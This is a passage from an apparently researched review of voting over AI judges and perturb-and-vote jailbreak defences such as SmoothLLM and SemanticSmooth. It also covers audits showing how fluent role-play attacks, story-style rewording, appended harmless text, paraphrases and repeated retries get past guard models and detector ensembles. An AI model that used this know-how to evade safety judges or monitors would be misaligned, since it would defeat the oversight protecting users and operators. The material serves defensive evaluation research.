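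But those suspicious replies greatly affect attack success rates, because evaluators usually count an attack as successful if a judge flags any of its replies. An attack with thousands of tries gives the judge thousands of chances to wrongly flag a reply. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision. If the measured success rate is 90% but only 30% of the judge's flags are right, the corrected rate is 27%. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

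### Combining the four judges

The researchers averaged the judges' scores, but the averages still showed no clear relationship with the human ratings. They also measured agreement among the judges with a concordance score, 1 − *H*(*p*), where *p* is the share of judges that flag a reply and *H* is the binary entropy, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). With four judges, the score is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.19 for a three-to-one split and 0 for a tie. On some requests, the judges were mostly wrong even though they agreed almost unanimously.

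The researchers also measured how much the judges' errors overlapped by checking each judge on the replies that all the others had misjudged. Three judges with overall accuracies between 51% and 59% were right on only 17% to 30% of these replies. Some of this overlap may come from a shared tendency to flag anything that resembles compliance, which would lead all the judges to misjudge the same harmless replies.

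The researchers conclude that ensembles of judges are not enough to fix the problem. Their evidence for this is strong when judgments are averaged or when agreement is treated as a sign of accuracy. However, they did not compare majority, any-flag and unanimity rules, and their four judges performed so close to chance that they are a poor basis for any vote.

Their first remedy is to correct success rates for the judge's precision, which requires a sample of human labels. They also recommend collecting several flagged replies to each request before declaring an attack successful. If each flag had an independent 22% chance of being right, at least one of ten flagged replies would be harmful 92% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because the judge can wrongly flag several replies to the same request for the same reason.

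The researchers released two datasets. JudgeStressTest, intended for testing new judges, contains 971 replies that at most one judge labelled correctly. ReliableBench keeps only the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, and this selection raised their average accuracy from 57% to 70%. The researchers chose those requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so the improvement may be smaller on new replies. An evaluation that uses only easily judged requests could also miss subtler harms.

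### Why a shared weakness survives a vote

In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues took 100 replies that people had already labelled, half of them harmful. They had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, a news report and a story while keeping its content. People who labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels gave the same label at least 99% of the time. Bullet points slightly improved the model judges' accuracy, but the story style led three of the four judges to miss more of the harmful replies.

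In a separate test, the researchers left the harmful text in place and added harmless answers before and after it. The last column of the table gives the misses in that test.

| Judge | Misses, original | Misses, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story | Misses, harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% | 90% |
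| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% | 28% |

There were only 50 harmful replies, so the largest increase from the story style, 24 percentage points, represents 12 replies. The direction of the change is still informative because the first three judges all missed more harm and raised fewer false alarms, as they would with higher thresholds for flagging harm.

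Voting cannot cancel a change that affects every voter in the same direction. Suppose five judges give a harmful reply scores that vary around 0.6, and each flags anything above 0.5. Averaging reduces the effect of that variation, but if a story style lowers every score by 0.2, the average falls to about 0.4, below the threshold. Adding more judges with the same weakness only brings the average closer to 0.4. Majority votes have the same problem. If the misses of HarmBench's classifier, ShieldGemma and WildGuard were independent within each style, a majority of the three would miss 7% of the harmful replies in the original style and 32% in the story style.

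Weaknesses that only some judges have are easier to fix. When the researchers added harmless text to the replies, WildGuard missed every harmful one, although it had been the most accurate judge on the originals. HarmBench's classifier missed no more than before. On these altered replies, a rule that flagged a reply if any of the four judges did would have missed at most 12% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 16% to 22% of the harmless ones. A rule that required three flags would have missed at least 90% of the harmful replies. But when the researchers appended a much longer harmless passage, the miss rate of HarmBench's classifier rose to 94%.

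### When people disagree about harm

All of these tests treat the human label as correct. For hate speech and other contested content, the label may depend on who gives it. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites an agreement score (kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) of only 0.46 among the people who labelled HateXplain, a hate speech dataset.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. After the researchers removed 19 careless raters, each conversation had 104 ratings. A safety expert also labelled every conversation, and five other experts checked the label.

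The crowd's majority label differed from the expert's on 34% of the conversations. On 30% the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and on 4% the reverse. A shortage of raters cannot explain most of this disagreement. If each rater had an independent 65% chance of calling a conversation safe, 104 raters would produce a "safe" majority about 99.9% of the time.

The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so their labels probably reflect company policy more closely than the crowd's do. Aroyo and colleagues could not fully separate sincere differences of opinion from mistakes or poorly designed questions. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so disagreement would probably be smaller on ordinary chats.

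### One standard or many

A single label is useful in practice because a platform has to remove a post or leave it up, and its users can reasonably expect similar posts to get similar treatment. To produce one, raters can apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this approach prescriptive. People can see the rule and challenge it. In the alternative, which the paper calls descriptive, raters give their own views and the dataset keeps the differences.

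One experiment shows how much labelling instructions matter. Researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement between raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

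Giving raters a short definition did not make them more consistent than asking for their opinion. Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement. This shows that the raters could apply the same rule, but they may not have thought it was right.

Critics object that majority labels hide who disagreed and why. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that majority voting silences minority perspectives on toxicity and safety, and that the resulting labels typically reflect a Western, white and male point of view. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) argues that majority labels can also be inconsistent. If different people rate two posts containing the same phrase, one post may be labeled "hate speech" and the other not.

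Using 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict how each of 18 raters would label a post, then took the majority of the predictions. This gave an F1 of 0.595, compared with 0.573 for a model trained on the raters' majority labels, and training took only slightly longer. On posts labelled for six emotions, the results were mixed.

Disagreement among the predicted votes also helped identify likely errors. The variance of the 18 predictions, which can range from 0 to 0.25, averaged 0.049 when the model's majority was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. Davani and colleagues suggest sending posts with high variance to human moderators. This would miss some errors, because the predicted raters agreed on the wrong label for a few posts.

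*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that makes the choice of voters explicit. An operator specifies the make-up of a jury, for example six men and six women. The software selects matching people from those who labelled the training data, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and combines the predictions. When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for toxic comments, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. Their juries included 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original dataset would have supplied. The predicted votes could, however, differ from how those people would have judged a comment.

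Ignoring raters who disagree with the majority can make a classifier look better than it is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the evaluation accounted for those raters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes the same problem for language-model judges. If an item has more than one defensible rating, a judge that disagrees with the majority label is not necessarily wrong.

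Differences between demographic groups may explain less of the disagreement than the debate suggests. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. They chose mostly borderline prompts, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%.

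Individual differences were still predictable. GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings with an average error of about 20 points when given that person's ratings of 100 other prompts, and about 25 points when given the group's average ratings instead. Selecting voters by demographic group alone would therefore capture only a small part of how people differ.

A platform can combine the two approaches by consulting people with different views when it writes its policy, then enforcing the policy consistently. A majority label is suitable for enforcement if the raters had detailed guidelines, but it is much weaker evidence of what the policy should be.

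### Models that disagree about the same rules

Even with a written policy, voters can read the rules differently. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, studied this on the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled each of 4,000 posts under Bluesky's policy, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.81, and a third settled disagreements. The team then gave several models that read both text and images the definitions of Bluesky's labels, its community guidelines and detailed rules for applying the labels.

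More detailed rules brought the models closer to the human labels and roughly halved the share of posts they flagged. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, of which people judged 2.7% unsafe, the best model had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Using the right policy also mattered for guard models. In a set of posts from verified organisations, people judged no posts unsafe, but Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.3% using its own harm categories and 4.5% using Bluesky's policy.

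To study cases where two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, disagreed, Majumdar and colleagues asked them to cite the rules that supported their decisions on posts Bluesky had already moderated. The models usually gave the same label, and when they did, they cited similar rules. The correlation between how often each model cited each rule was 0.82 when the labels matched and 0.58 when they differed. On posts that Gemma called rude and Qwen called safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions. The models may have cited rules to justify their labels after the fact, but the pattern suggests that they interpreted the policy differently.

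People could not easily settle these disputes. Two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and chose which model had made the better decision, or chose both or neither. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.27. On posts that one model called rude and the other safe, they agreed on the better decision 40% of the time. A lack of guidance may explain some of their disagreement, because Bluesky relies on human moderators to apply the "rude" label and does not publish the rules they follow.

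*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) found similar disagreements over the rules for chatbots. Three AI models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judged whether replies complied with OpenAI's published specification for its models. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles.

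The voting rule had a large effect. The researchers looked for requests on which all five OpenAI models they tested broke the specification or came close enough to be ambiguous. Among requests that had drawn very different answers from those models, 9.7% met this description when a majority of judges had to object to each reply, and 49.4% did when one objection was enough.

### What a split vote means

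A split vote may be noise, either because a voter gives different answers to the same question or because a voter made an isolated mistake that the voter would correct on a second look. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) found many simple mistakes in 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities. About one action in seven belonged to a case on which moderators had made opposite decisions, and nearly half of these involved a bot. In one case, a bot removed a comment about body fat because its keyword filter for racism included "europoor", which the commenter had used as a joking self-description. Extra votes or a quick human check can correct errors like this.

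If the policy is ambiguous, each voter may answer consistently but rely on a different part of the text from the others. Another vote then shows only which reading is more common among the chosen models. The remedy is to clarify the rule, add examples and ask the voters again, which Röttger and colleagues' results suggest can remove much of the disagreement. Ambiguity may also partly explain the unstable verdicts on copyright requests in Larsen's experiment.

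People who all understand a rule can still disagree, because of their values, about what it should allow. The result of a vote then depends on who votes. A panel of five commercial models does not represent any particular community, so its majority has no special authority on such a question. Someone responsible for the policy has to decide, and can use a breakdown of who disagreed to see whom the decision would affect.

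An operator can often tell these cases apart by repeating the judgment, asking each voter which rule it applied, and checking whether a clearer rule changes the result. Sending every split vote to one human reviewer is simpler and works well when the split comes from noise, but on posts like the disputed Bluesky ones, the result may depend on which reviewer is on duty.

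## Voting over altered copies of a prompt

In the experiments described so far, every voter read the same prompt. Perturb-and-vote gives each voter a slightly different version, and developers have mainly used it against jailbreaks.

### How SmoothLLM works

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known version, *SmoothLLM*. It works with an existing chat model and needs no access to the model's internals. It makes *N* copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. It can replace scattered characters (a swap), insert extra ones, or overwrite one continuous stretch (a patch). The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because SmoothLLM doesn't detect whether there is an attack string or where it is.

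The chat model then replies to each copy, and a judge labels each reply 1 if it counts as a jailbreak and 0 if it doesn't. The vote is

*V* = 1 if (*J*₁ + *J*₂ + … + *J*ₙ) / *N* > γ, and 0 otherwise,

where the *J*s are the labels of the *N* replies and γ is normally ½. The user receives one of the replies whose label matches *V*.

Suppose three of ten copies produce harmful instructions and seven produce refusals. The average label is 0.3, so *V* is 0 and the user gets a refusal. If six copies had produced harmful instructions, the user would get one of those six, even though the other four replies were harmless. An operator with a reliable judge would do better to withhold every reply the judge flags. But many judges in this research only search for set phrases of refusal, so they also give a 1 to a helpful answer to a harmless question. With such a judge, the vote determines whether the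 user gets an answer or a refusal, and a majority rule prevents one stray refusal from blocking a harmless question.

### Attack strings that stop working

SmoothLLM relies on a weakness of GCG, an attack that adds to the prompt a string found by automated search. GCG succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2, two open-weight models from 2023. Robey and colleagues found that changing 10% of the string's characters could cut these rates to below 1%.

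They turned this observation into an assumption called *k*-instability. An attack string is *k*-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least *k* of the string's characters have changed, and works whenever fewer have. Let α be the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy. The defence succeeds if the attack fails on at least half the copies, which has probability

Σ C(*N*, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*,

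where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. This is the jury theorem applied to a single prompt, with altered copies as jurors.

The average Llama 2 attack prompt in the study had 168 characters, including 95 in the attack string. Altering 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. The table shows how often the attack would then get through for three values of *k*.

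| *k* | Attack fails on one copy (α) | Gets through, 1 copy | Gets through, 2 copies | Gets through, 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.008% | almost never |
| 8 | 78% | 22% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 39% | 61% | 37% | 66% |

When α is above one half, the failure probability shrinks exponentially as *N* grows. In the last row, the attack survives in most copies, and ten copies do worse than one. Two copies do well because a tie counts in favour of the defence, so the attack has to succeed on both. This rule helps explain why adding one copy cut GCG's success against Vicuna from 98% to 13.9% in the swap experiment.

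With more than six copies, swaps reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both models. This result is now mostly of historical interest because the models are old and GCG is the kind of attack that the assumption describes. Against PAIR, which produces fluent text, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. *SoK* (2026), a survey with its own tests, ran nine attacks against Llama 3.1 8B protected by SmoothLLM. Their success rates ranged from 0% to 60% and averaged 20%.

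### A certificate for strings that usually fail

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that *k*-instability did not hold on small versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Attack success fell gradually as more characters were changed and levelled off above zero. For GCG attacks on Llama 2 with character swaps, the fitted success rate after *k* changes was 0.292*e*^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013, so about 1.3% of attacks would succeed after any number of changes.

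Their replacement, (*k*, ε)-instability, allows for some survivors. Once at least *k* characters of the string have changed, the attack may still succeed, but with probability at most ε. It follows that

α ≥ (1 − ε) × the probability that at least *k* changes land in the string,

and this lower limit goes into the same voting formula.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an operator wants to stop at least 95% of attacks and accepts an ε of 0.05. The fitted curve drops below 5% at six changed characters, so *k* is 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string. When 24 characters are changed at random, at least six of the changes land in the attack string 97.8% of the time, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 0.929. They suggest ten copies, but by their formula two would stop 99.5% of attacks and ten would stop 99.998%.

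The last figure is too optimistic to rely on. It holds only if every attack string fails on at least 92.9% of its altered copies, but the fitted curve is an average over many strings. The curve would look the same at that point if one string in twenty survived every alteration and the rest survived none. Ten copies would then stop about 95% of the strings, and using a thousand would not stop any more. This mixed-difficulty problem also limits repeated sampling.

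The certificate therefore guarantees that the defence fails no more often than the formula allows, but only if the string is (*k*, ε)-unstable and the judge labels replies correctly. An operator can't check the first condition for a string that nobody has sent yet. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence, and they note that PAIR's prompts need a larger *k* for the same ε.

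### Masking words

Random characters make a prompt hard to read, so some variants hide whole words instead. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, have the model fill in the hidden words before it answers. When their method hides a large share of the words (the cutoff is 60%), it deletes them instead of having the model guess, because guesses would change the meaning too much.

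The researchers tested the method on Vicuna 13B with 30% of the words hidden. The model refused all of the saved GCG prompts that had jailbroken it without a defence, and 68% of PAIR attacks aimed directly at the defended system. SmoothLLM's best results were 86% and 56%. When SmoothLLM altered 30% of the characters, refusals of the GCG prompts fell to 24%, largely because the model often replied that it couldn't understand the prompt. The researchers did not count that reply as a refusal. The method's mathematical certificate applies only to ordinary classification, such as sorting news by topic, not to jailbreaks.

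Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, offer a certificate for jailbreaks. Their system masks random tokens in the user's text, leaves the application's own instructions visible, and takes a majority vote across the altered copies on whether to refuse. They also fine-tune the model to judge incomplete text. On Llama 3, the system cut the success rate of GCG-type attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. It kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts, compared with 74.3% for character-level noise.

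The certificate works because a changed token can affect only the copies that show it. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and each copy shows 20 of them. Two changed tokens leave 64% of the copies untouched, so if 90% of the copies originally voted to refuse, at least 54% still do. Three changed tokens can affect 49% of the copies, which is enough to overturn the majority, so the certificate covers up to two changed tokens.

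Cheng and colleagues state a looser condition than this argument allows. In the same example, it would certify nine changed tokens, even though 88% of the copies would then include at least one of them. Their certified distances are therefore probably too large, though the measured attack rates don't depend on the certificate. Even a correct certificate would cover only a few changed tokens, not a completely rewritten request.

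### Paraphrasing the prompt

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes SemanticSmooth, which alters each copy of a prompt in a way meant to preserve its meaning. A language model corrects the prompt's spelling, changes its tense, substitutes synonyms, or translates, summarises, paraphrases or reformats it. A small trained network chooses among these options for each prompt. It learned to choose summaries and reformatting more often for attacks, and light edits more often for ordinary requests.

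The researchers then aimed attacks directly at Vicuna 13B defended by SemanticSmooth. PAIR succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 48% under SmoothLLM with swaps and 76% without a defence. AutoDAN, another automated attack that uses readable text, succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 56% under SmoothLLM and 90% without a defence. SemanticSmooth also reduced performance on harmless requests much less than SmoothLLM did. In an instruction-following test, the model met 44.2% of the requirements with SemanticSmooth, compared with 18.7% with SmoothLLM and 46.8% undefended. Each attack test used only 50 harmful requests, and the network had trained on other prompts from PAIR and from the same instruction-following dataset, which probably helped its scores.

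A second set of tests in the paper shows how easily replaying saved prompts can make a defence look better than it is. The researchers used prompts that had already beaten the undefended model. PAIR's prompts rarely contain spelling errors, so correcting the spelling should hardly affect them, yet it cut their success rate on Vicuna from 100% to 52%. When PAIR attacked the spell-checked system directly, the success rate fell only from 76% to 68%. Many of the saved prompts had probably succeeded partly by luck and would have failed on a second try even without a defence.

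### Disrupting and then rectifying

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its system damages characters or words in each copy, then has a model rewrite it using one of SemanticSmooth's seven operations. The chat model answers the rewritten copies, and the system takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. If the vote favours answering, the user gets a reply to the original prompt, so a poor rewrite cannot make that reply worse.

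The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, the newest of the four models tested. The first three columns of results show the success of attacks prepared against the undefended model. AutoDAN-Turbo is a later attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. SemanticSmooth and disrupt-and-rectify both used a trained network to choose the rewriting operation.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | PAIR aimed at the defence | Instruction-following accuracy |
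|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | – | 61.6% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 28% | 31.3% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2.4% | 14% | 46% | 16% | 56.2% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 12% | 58.0% |

Of these three defences, disrupt-and-rectify stopped the most attacks and did the least damage to harmless requests. Across the four models, it lowered instruction-following accuracy by 1.4 to 3.6 percentage points. It still let through more than a third of the AutoDAN-Turbo attacks on Qwen, and the researchers adapted only one attack, PAIR, to it.

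The "guaranteed" in the paper's title refers to a theorem. To stop attacks with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough that

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / (2*N*)).

With ten copies and a target of 95%, α must be at least 0.887. This requirement is cautious, since the exact voting formula reaches 95% with an α of only 0.70. The theorem shows how much voting improves a defence that already works on most copies, but it doesn't show that α is high enough for any particular attack.

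### An audit with fluent attacks

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested these defences against attacks that contain no odd characters. Their 100 jailbreak prompts, most of which came from more than 40 public sources, use role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and similar framing. For each of six defences, they stated the assumption it relies on and predicted the results if that assumption failed. They then ran the defences on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, which gave 13,800 records. Llama Guard 3 labelled the replies, and three people checked some of its labels.

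Three of the six defences vote over altered copies. The table gives their attack success rates on single prompts.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Masking and restoring | SemanticSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 36% | 32% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 28% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all six | 13.3% | 15.2% | 10.7% | 16.0% |

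None of the three protected both of the vulnerable models. Pratap and colleagues trace SmoothLLM's failure to its assumption that the attack sits in a short, fragile string. In a role-play prompt, the attack lies in the meaning of the whole text, and a model can still follow the story when 10% of the text's characters are wrong. Nearly every altered copy therefore still carries the attack, and the vote mostly reproduces what the model would have done without it.

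The other two methods fail for a related reason. A faithful paraphrase of a harmful request is still harmful, and when the software hides 30% of the words in a persona prompt, the model can usually infer them from the rest.

Two input filters in the audit had the same trouble with fluent text. Erase-and-check deletes text from the end of a prompt and checks what remains. The attack success rate was 13.2% whether the filter deleted a tenth of the prompt or half. A filter for improbable text flagged none of 3,000 records. The sixth defence monitors whole conversations, so its results aren't comparable.

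The most striking result, the rise from 24% to 38% on Phi-4, could be due to chance. Its *p*-value is about 0.03, but the audit included 30 such comparisons, uncorrected for their number, so one or two results like this could arise by chance. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random characters disturb the surface features that trigger a refusal in a model that is already close to complying, but they did not test this explanation. The fall on Granite from 56% to 28% with masking is statistically stronger (*p* < 0.001). Four of the models refused every undefended prompt, so only the other two could improve. The audit is good evidence that these defences give no dependable protection against fluent attacks, but weaker evidence that they make models less safe.

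### Whether paraphrasing repairs the weakness

PAIR's prompts are fluent too, yet SemanticSmooth more than halved their success on Vicuna, even when PAIR attacked the defense directly. A plausible reason is that a summary may drop the fictional setting and leave only the request, which the model has learned to refuse.

The audit shows that the benefit doesn't carry over reliably to other models and prompts, though it doesn't refute that result. It describes using seven rewrites per prompt but doesn't mention training the network that selects them, so it may have tested a weaker version of SemanticSmooth. Even so, the defence depends on unfaithful rewrites that drop the prompt's framing but keep its request.

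Other tests also found that rewording a prompt can make attacks more successful. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), attacks on Mistral 7B succeeded more often with paraphrasing than with no defense, although the researchers drew only one reply per prompt. *SoK* reports that attack success on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 2.5%, already a low rate, to 6.5% with paraphrasing and 8.0% with SmoothLLM.

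A further problem with guard models is that rewording flips their unsafe verdicts more often than their safe ones. Pinneri and Louizos paraphrased texts that Llama Guard 3 8B had confidently scored as unsafe, and half of those texts had at least one paraphrase that the model labelled safe. Only 0.25% of the texts it had confidently scored as safe had a paraphrase that it labelled unsafe. The unsafe group may have been small, since most of the texts were harmless.

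Pinneri and Louizos also tried training guard models to give every paraphrase the average score of its set. The models became more consistent, partly by scoring everything as safer, and their accuracy fell by about 0.7 points for the larger models and 1.3 for the smaller ones. A more cautious target, usually below the middle of the set's safety scores, raised accuracy by 2.4 to 2.8 points. They used averaging only in training, but an operator who averages a guard's scores over paraphrases should check whether this also shifts the scores towards "safe".

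### The price in calls and damaged prompts

These defences alter harmless prompts as well as attacks. With 20 copies and only 5% of the characters changed, SmoothLLM lowered Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 76.7% to 70.3%. The alterations can also increase false refusals. In *SoK*, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8% of harmless test prompts without a defence, 10% with SmoothLLM and 33.2% with paraphrasing.

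SmoothLLM needs one model reply per copy, and a defence that rewrites the copies needs a second call for each. With ten copies, disrupt-and-rectify makes ten rewrites and ten replies, then one more reply if the vote favours answering. Lin and colleagues measured 7.7 seconds per prompt for ten copies, 1.6 seconds for two and 0.7 seconds for the baseline. Two copies were enough to keep GCG's success rate on Llama 2 at 1% or less. But with two copies a single refusal decides the vote, so one bad rewrite is enough to get a harmless prompt refused. Lin and colleagues also reported the two-copy setting only against GCG.

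A cascade that votes only on prompts that a lightweight filter flags would avoid most of these calls. But a filter that checks for odd characters would pass the role-play prompts in the audit to the undefended model.

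## Tests by attackers who adapt to several detectors

An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and keeps changing the input until one version gets through. This changes how often voting detectors fail together. On a fixed test set, that rate depends on which inputs the set happens to contain, but an adaptive attacker searches for inputs that every detector misses.

### Why correlations from fixed inputs may not hold

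Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of harmful messages and jointly miss 1%. If ordinary users send 10,000 harmful messages, about 100 get past both. An attacker needs to find only one such message and can then send close variants of it. The same detectors may then jointly miss close to 100% of the attacker's messages.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different checks on an AI agent's planned actions, such as deleting a database, miss the same ones. The test had no attacker and included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of them, and a language-model judge missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. But when two judges each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, almost five times the 1.1% expected.

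Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate. This number is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For those two judges it is ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or 1.3. Across all the pairs, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, while the rules and a judge were equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1. Adding a judge from another company did not help much.

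These figures favour combining rules with a judge, but Yang warns against relying on the figures when an attacker is looking for actions that both miss. The rules missed about 6% of the actions in two collections and 53% in a third, because the third covered cloud services and other subjects that the rules did not target. An attacker who knows the rules can word an action so that none of them matches, which leaves only the judge to detect it.

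The same caution applies to the GovTech results for panels of judges, because Le and colleagues generated their attacks against public service chatbots, not against the judges they combined.

### How retries wear down a vote

If each of five independent detectors misses 10% of harmful inputs, a majority vote misses only 0.86%, but an attacker can try again. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt gets through, assuming attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

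| Attempts | One detector | Majority of five | Any-flag with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.86% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 65% | 8.2% | 0.01% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 58% | 0.1% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 98.6% | 0.5% |

On average, an attacker would need 10 attempts against the single detector and about 117, roughly twelve times as many, against the majority vote. The extra attempts matter if each one costs money or risks a banned account, but much less if the attacker can automate them and open new accounts. The results in the any-flag column look far better, but they depend most heavily on the assumption of independence, and the rule raises many more false alarms.

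Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure can be lower or higher than 58%. It is lower for an attacker who pursues a single request that the detectors handle well. Suppose only one harmful request in 20 can get past the vote, with a 17% chance per attempt. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.86%, but 100 attempts at one randomly chosen request have only about a 5% chance of at least one success. An attacker who would accept any of the requests can try 100 different ones once each, which again gives a 58% chance of at least one success.

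The figure is higher if the attacker learns from failures. Suppose each failed attempt raises the next one's chance of success by another 0.86 percentage points. The attacker would then have about an 85% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts, compared with 16% if the chance per attempt stayed constant.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested layered safeguards against attackers who knew about them. They protected two older open-weight chat models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B, with seven safeguards, and tried to obtain 100 harmful behaviours from each model. They focused on Vicuna because its safety training is weak, and a model that attacks almost never beat would produce too few failures to show whether safeguards fail together.

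Alotaibi and Ahmed used two automated attacks that write fluent text. The first, here called the search attack, tested a median of 720 candidate prompts per behaviour. In the second, here called the rewriting attack, a language model revised the request after reading the target's replies, with a median of 24 candidates per behaviour. They ran each attack three times with different random seeds, so each attack success rate in the table is based on 300 attempts. The last column is based on 100 harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones.

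| Safeguard on Vicuna | How it works | Search attack succeeds | Rewriting attack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | flags improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | flags unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | reads the model's early activations | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | reads activations halfway through the model | 73% | 21% | 26% |
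| Refusal-priming prompt | adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturb-and-vote | votes over four altered copies | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | classifies prompts and replies | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Five of the seven safeguards had no measurable effect on the search attack. The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of the harmful requests when Alotaibi and Ahmed sent them unchanged, but none of the 300 prompts that the search attack produced.

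Perturb-and-vote helped a little. In one of the three runs, prompts found by searching against the unprotected model succeeded 76% of the time on that model and 54% when perturb-and-vote was added. When the search targeted perturb-and-vote, its prompts succeeded 60% of the time. As in the SemanticSmooth tests, reusing the prompts found against the unprotected model would have overstated the protection.

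The guard model stopped the search attack nearly every time, but the rewriting attack still succeeded 19% of the time. The guard's measured benefit against the rewriting attack was small, since that attack succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguard. A larger budget can't explain why the rewriting attack did better against the guard, because it tested about a thirtieth as many candidates. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the guard flagged the search attack's prompts as jailbreaks, while the rewriting attack made requests look harmless. The comparison may understate the guard's benefit, because attacks on a protected model could start from prompts found against the unprotected one and then continue searching.

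### Which behaviours remain vulnerable

A test for shared weaknesses can check whether the same behaviours remain vulnerable when an attacker targets each safeguard separately, or whether two safeguards miss the same prompt. An operator also needs to know how often an attacker defeats the whole system. These results can differ, because a prompt that gets a behaviour past a likelihood filter may not get the same behaviour past a guard model.

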